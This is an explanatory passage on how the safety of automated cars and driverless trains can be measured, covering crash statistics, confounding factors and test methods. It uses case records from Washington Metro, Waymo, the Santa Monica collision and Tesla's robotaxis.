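Let r be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving N miles without a death is:

(1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

To say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a tester needs this chance to be 5% or less. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rN must be at least 3. After N miles without a death, the upper limit on the rate is therefore:

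r = 3 / N

The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Putting that into the formula gives N = 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover this distance. At 2 fatal accidents per 10 million flights, the rate quoted earlier for commercial jets, a pilotless airliner would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident.

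The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance. One death raises the distance required to about 435 million miles.

In 2016 the commentary site Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The objection is correct, since the formula assumes independent events, but counting crashes changes the answer by less than 10%. The site also calculated that 67 million miles would be enough at 50% confidence. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would pass that test half the time, and many slightly worse cars would pass too.

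Comparing a hybrid with full automation is harder than comparing either with a known crash rate, because chance affects both results. Suppose one design averages 2 serious crashes per 10 million miles, the other averages 3, and each drives m blocks of 10 million miles.

1. The designs will have about 2m and 3m crashes, a difference of m.
2. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count equals its average. The variance of the difference is 2m + 3m = 5m, so its standard deviation is √(5m).
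3. At the usual 5% level, researchers accept a difference as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero.
4. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is called 80% power. For that, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above the limit, or 2.8 in total. So m = 2.8 × √(5m).
5. Squaring both sides and dividing by m gives m = 2.8² × 5, or about 39.

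Each arm therefore needs about 390 million miles, over which the two designs would have roughly 78 and 118 serious crashes. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would take nearly two years to complete one arm.

If the computer is already good, the person can only make a small difference, and small differences take far more driving to detect. Detecting a fall from 2 serious crashes to 1.8 would take about 7.4 billion miles in each arm. Researchers can measure more common events instead. Kalra and Paddock's figure for driving without a reported injury is only 3.9 million miles. But a design that prevents many minor injuries may not prevent deaths.

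### Different roads and different drivers

A large number of miles does not make a comparison fair if the systems being compared were used on different roads. People use automation mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The table uses invented figures to show how this can reverse the result.

| | Manual driving | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million motorway miles | 1.0 | 1.2 |
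| Crashes per million city miles | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Share of miles on motorways | 30% | 90% |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Automation appears to halve the crash rate, although the automated cars crash more often per mile on each kind of road. If they had driven the same mix of roads as the manual cars, they would have had 3.9 crashes per million miles, about a quarter more than the manual cars did. Researchers can make this correction for road type, weather and time of day, but only if they know the mileage in each condition. Lin and colleagues note that the companies hold the best mileage data and have an interest in the result.

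The drivers may differ too. According to the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries and Deaths* (2017), drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest crash rates per mile in the United States, and those in their sixties were the safest by most measures. If people in their sixties buy most of the cars with automation, those cars will crash less often than others even when the system is off.

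Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may take over just before a collision. The automation in the Uber car in Tempe disengaged 0.02 seconds before the impact. A study that assigned crashes to whoever was in control at the moment of impact would have blamed the operator alone. Researchers should therefore count any crash soon after a handover against the hybrid. To account for drivers choosing when to use the automation, they could make it available to each owner only in randomly chosen weeks.

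### An average driver or an attentive one?

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If removing those crashes removed 41% of the deaths, the death rate would fall from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A driverless car would then need 466 million death-free miles to match that rate, instead of 275 million. This exaggerates the effect somewhat, since some of those crashes would have happened anyway.

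The right benchmark depends on the decision. A government considering replacing ordinary traffic with automated cars should compare them with the average driver, because they would replace drunk drivers as well as sober ones. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and one with a careful professional driver should use the careful driver as the benchmark. An assessment of a supervised car should be based on how its owner actually behaves after months of use. Comparing full automation with an average driver, but assuming that the hybrid's driver is always attentive, would favour the hybrid.

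The benchmark also changes over time. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle designs. A new automated car should therefore be compared with a person driving a new car with automatic emergency braking, since comparing it with an old car would make the automation look better than it is.

### Tests that create the danger

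Researchers can learn more from each mile by causing the rare event themselves. In fault injection, they make part of the system fail and record what happens. George and colleagues did this in their motorcyclist experiment, which also included a second motorcyclist who rode past without conflict.

Such a test measures how often people fail to correct a fault, but the crash rate also depends on how often faults occur. Drivers who meet a fault in every trial also expect the next one. Giving each person a single surprise fault after a long, uneventful drive would be more realistic, but it would require many more people. If 20% of drivers failed to correct the fault, measuring that share to within 5 percentage points would require about 250 drivers.

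To test the computer driving alone, engineers can fill a simulator or test track with traffic that reproduces human drivers' mistakes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often each mistake happens until the mix of simulated crashes matches real statistics. The method assumes that if a mistake happens twice as often, it causes twice as many crashes, which may not hold when two mistakes combine.

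Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, and had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested. Researchers can use a test like this to reject a poor system without putting the public at risk. A computer-alone result applies only to the computer tested, so Autoware's result is no guide to how a commercial driverless taxi would perform.

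Researchers can also use formal models to try to prove that a design is safe. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) derived a simple 13-state model from a computer simulation of how a driver perceives, decides and acts while following another car. They then treated driving as a game in which the automation, the driver and the traffic each choose their moves. Software searched for a strategy that would keep the car from hitting the one ahead, whatever the modelled driver did.

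In this method, a level of automation is a list of moves the computer may make. In one design the computer might only warn the driver, while in another it can also brake. If no strategy is safe with warnings alone, the designers allow braking and search again. They can compare several levels under identical conditions and find a weak design before anyone builds it. In the example, the computer left the driver alone when the gap was safe, gave a hint when the gap was shrinking, and braked when the gap became critical.

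The proof holds only if real people behave like the model. Nobody drove in this study, and a driver who faints or presses the wrong pedal may do something that none of the 13 states includes. The proof also covers only the hazard in the model, a car ahead on a single-lane road.

Companies often combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a driverless taxi might include track tests, simulations, crash records and an explanation of what the car does when a sensor fails. For a hybrid, the company also has to justify its assumptions about the person. A reviewer should challenge claims such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within about four seconds.

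Lin and colleagues point out that a safety case concerns a single system. A hybrid and a driverless vehicle could each have a convincing safety case, and the regulator would still not know which was safer.

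## What does the record of driverless trains and cars show?

Passengers have ridden driverless metros since the early 1980s, and driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles. Metros are easier to automate because engineers can control almost everything that gets near the train.

### Four grades of train automation

A computer can do two jobs on a train. Automatic train protection (ATP) prevents the train from speeding or passing a red signal, whoever is driving. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, accelerating, holding a speed and braking for the next station. The four grades of automation describe how much a person on board still has to do.

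| Grade | Who drives between stations | Who closes the doors and starts the train | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, with ATP as a safeguard | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Computer | Driver | Driver in the cab, ready to take over |
| 3 | Computer | Attendant or computer | Attendant, who need not sit at the front |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | None required |

London's Victoria line has run at grade 2 since 1968. London's Docklands Light Railway runs at grade 3, and Line 14 of the Paris Metro runs at grade 4.

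A grade 2 driver supervises a computer much as the driver of a partially automated car does, and has the same trouble staying alert. But automatic train protection also checks the train's speed and position, so a moment's inattention is less dangerous than on a motorway.

### Why a closed track suits a computer

A metro train can't swerve, so the computer controls only its speed. Every other train on the line follows the same signalling system, and the track has no cyclists or delivery vans. The main hazard is a person or an object on the track, and a driver can do little about that. A train travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 1.2 m/s² needs 167 m to stop. If somebody falls onto the track 100 m ahead, the train hits them at about 46 km/h, even if the driver brakes instantly.

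Platform doors open only when a train is standing behind them, which keeps people from falling onto the track. This removes much of the reason for having somebody watch the track from the front of the train. Some driverless lines instead use sensors that detect a person on the track.

A train in trouble can usually stop and wait, but stopping is dangerous in a tunnel that is filling with smoke. Many systems therefore try to bring a burning train to the next station, where passengers can get out.

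Serious accidents on driverless metros are too rare to give a useful rate, but individual cases show what can go wrong. In June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the line, injuring more than a dozen passengers. Because of a broken wire, the command to change direction had not reached the motors. A driver would probably have noticed within a second or two that the train was moving backwards, but the designers had not made the computer check for it.

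In May 2021, a failure of the manual backup, not the everyday automation, caused a collision on a driverless train line in Kuala Lumpur. A member of staff was driving a broken-down train by hand when he set off in the wrong direction and collided with a train full of passengers, injuring more than 200 people.

### Who still runs a driverless line

Control-room staff watch the whole line, speak to passengers over intercoms, respond to alarms and decide whether to hold or evacuate a train. Other staff work in stations or move around the line. They help passengers, free jammed doors and drive a broken-down train by hand if the control room can't restart it.

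Even a train line with drivers depends on its control room. Controllers on Washington's Metro use one computer system to manage train traffic, electric power and station equipment, according to *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent agency that oversees the Metro.

### Washington's return to automatic driving

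Washington's Metro is close to a natural experiment because it has switched from automatic to manual driving and back. Its trains have been able to drive themselves since it opened in 1976. On 22 June 2009, a Red Line train in automatic operation hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people and injuring 80, according to The GW Hatchet (2025). The moving train's operator applied the emergency brake too late.

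The equipment that detects trains was at fault. It uses a current in the rails to show whether a section of track is occupied, but a faulty circuit made the section with the stopped train look empty. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* quotes the finding that the moving train was still receiving commands to travel at 55 mph when it hit the stopped one. Investigators found that ATO was not at fault (Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns*).

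The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro, nevertheless switched to manual driving for the next 15 years. Operators now controlled the motor and brakes but still depended on the same train detection. In the conditions at Fort Totten, an operator driving manually would also have received a command for 55 mph and could have prevented the collision only by seeing the stopped train early enough.

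Automatic operation returned to the Washington Metro's Red Line in December 2024 and to all other lines by June 2025. Operators still work the doors, make announcements and watch the track, so the trains run at grade 2 automation. Operators also drive by hand in severe weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when crews are working on the line. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) reports that WMATA's draft plans described manual driving as the safest mode in such cases.

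**Station overruns.** Trains soon began to miss their stopping points more often. WMATA introduced countermeasures on 31 December 2024, just over two weeks after the restart (WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection*, 2025). By the following spring, trains had overrun stations 217 times, and WMSC refused to let WMATA extend automatic operation to other lines (Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*). It approved automatic operation on the next two lines in May.

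The total is hard to judge without the number of stops. If Red Line trains made 10,000 stops a day, 217 overruns in four months would be about one overrun in every 5,500 stops. An overrun is usually a nuisance rather than a danger, unless the doors open where there is no platform.

People caused some of the overruns. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025) describes a button that cancels the next station stop. An operator who pressed it overrode the computer, so the train could run past the station. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Events* (2025) lists steps required of WMATA, including a schedule for disabling the button on one series of trains.

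Passing a red signal is much more serious, because another train may be ahead. WMATA said in June 2025 that no train in automatic operation had passed one since the restart (Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025)). A train that passed a red signal at Eastern Market station that April was not in automatic operation (WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Eastern Market Station* (2026)).

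The figures for the whole system are less clear. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Yard* (2026) gives 14 cases in 2024 and 11 in 2025, while WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection* (2026) gives 12 for 2025. There were 11 in the first half of 2026. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, at least 11 of the 23 cases since January 2025 would fall in those six months by chance about 11% of the time, so the rise may not be real. The totals also include rail yards and maintenance vehicles, where WMATA doesn't use automatic operation, so they can't show whether the computer or the operators were better at obeying signals.

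A trip along the whole Red Line became 8 minutes shorter. WMATA expected to save about 3 minutes on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines and 1 to 2 minutes on the Yellow and Green. But WMATA also raised the speed limit to as much as 75 mph, so automatic driving accounts for only part of the gain.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis, unlike metros, are not protected from other traffic, so their crash record is a harder test of automation. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

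Waymo's headline figure is 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, up from the 90% reduction it reported at 127 million miles. The table gives crash counts calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The approximate 95% intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
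|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Waymo's crash figures come from reports it must file with the federal government. The human figures come from police reports and leave out motorways and vehicles such as lorries. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary across a city. It also raises the human figure for all injury crashes, since an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

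Both sides of the comparison count the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. Suppose two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is based only on its own cars' miles, so it should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

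Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. The largest gain was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%).

The gain is smaller for rear-end crashes. In the latest figures, Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. A computer that brakes well can avoid hitting the car in front, but it can do less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

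### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. This excluded trivial contacts, which companies also had to report.

The researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The Waymo car was definitely or possibly the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes.

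The study is a preprint, and deciding which crashes to count took some judgement. The mileage figures came from Waymo, because no other company published enough of them. Still, the researchers had no obvious reason to favour Waymo, and their different method also gave a large reduction. The results for cyclists were much less certain. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, slightly more than would be expected of human drivers, but too few to show whether it does better or worse than they do.

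### Objections to the comparison

A benchmark that covers a whole city may misrepresent the streets where taxis work. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the wider urban area, or about 1.9 after the same adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its human benchmark but only 64% lower than the adjusted figure from Teoh and colleagues.

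The difference probably arises mostly because Waymo gives extra weight to busy central districts, where its cars often drive. In Phoenix, the two human figures match once both are adjusted. Waymo's method is fairer in principle, but the 90% figure depends on that weighting. Either figure would be a substantial improvement.

Some critics argue that comparing Waymo's new, expensive cars with the average vehicle mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking (Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026)). The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to test this, using claims from 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, although the comparison was not independent of Waymo.

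The average crash rate for human drivers also includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo can't compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways and includes no significant snowfall. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on streets mapped in advance. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, which may put Waymo at a disadvantage. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, perhaps because taxis work more at night.

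Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. This can't explain most of the reduction, however, because airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to give a separate result for deaths. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show an improvement on the 2013 national rate. Fault also complicates any count of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died.

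Koopman argues that summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and traffic jams, according to Infobae. He has a point, since crash rates don't count cars that block an ambulance or pass a school bus. But a raw count of crashes can make the cars look more dangerous than they are. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, and Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of earlier reports on such cars serious enough that someone might have called the police. The reporting threshold has risen since, so the share is probably higher now.

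### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

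Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the side of the road.

Waymo said that its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before it hit her, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The impact at 14 mph would have had more than five times as much energy, because energy grows with the square of the speed.

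That claim depends on a small difference in reaction time. If both brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 m. The modelled driver therefore starts braking 2 m later, or about a quarter of a second later at 17 mph.

The model also assumes that the driver would have been going 17 mph. A careful driver might have slowed beside a line of parents dropping off children. If the Waymo car took 0.3 seconds to react, the girl appeared about 5.4 m ahead of it. A driver going 10 mph who reacted 0.25 seconds later than the car would have needed only 3.8 m to stop.

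Waymo may be right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, and its critics may also be right that a careful person would not have needed to react so fast. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

### Why Tesla's robotaxis don't settle the question

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). The monitor normally sat in the passenger seat and, TechSpot reports, had a switch to stop the car. The service was therefore a hybrid, although a person in that seat has fewer ways to intervene than one behind the wheel.

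Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's cars had driven about 800,000 miles by the time they had 14 reported crashes, or one every 57,000 miles. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in 50 million miles, or one every 134,000 miles. Tesla's rate looks more than twice as high, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With only 14 crashes, the 95% interval for Tesla runs from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

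Tesla and Waymo differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that the human monitors made the cars less safe. The companies use different software and sensors, and Waymo had years more practice. They also drove in different places, and the reporting rules changed in between. Tesla's total included a collision with an animal and another while reversing at 6 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*.

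The monitors also prevented an unknown number of crashes, as Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* points out. If they prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the software alone would have crashed twice as often. To show how many they prevented, Tesla would have to publish every intervention and replay each one without the monitor, as Waymo did with its 2019 test drives. TechSpot notes that Tesla gives much less detail about its crashes than other companies do.

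Tesla has since begun running cars without monitors. From mid-June to mid-July 2026, it reported two crashes involving these cars in Texas, both while the Tesla was stationary (EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026)). Without the number of miles these cars drove, it is hard to tell whether removing the monitors made any difference.

### Removing the driver but keeping the staff

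Neither metros nor driverless taxis show how a computer performs entirely on its own. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely, so its crash rates reflect the work of its remote agents as well as its software. The crash rates are good evidence for running taxis without drivers in the cities studied, but they don't show that Waymo could operate without its remote staff.

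People also decide when the automation should run. Washington's controllers can let an operator switch off ATP, for instance to move a train with a fault. The operator and the controller then have to protect the train themselves. After a train passed a red signal in February 2026, the WMSC examined four cases from two days earlier in which controllers had let operators switch off ATP, to find out whether the controllers had restricted access to the track ahead and set a speed limit.

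Putting a trained operator back in every Waymo car might prevent some of the remaining crashes, since operators seem to have prevented nearly two thirds of the contacts in the 2019 tests. But the cars now have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, and some of those happen when another driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo. An operator who covered 50,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once every 30 years, and would have to stay alert the whole time to have a chance of preventing it.
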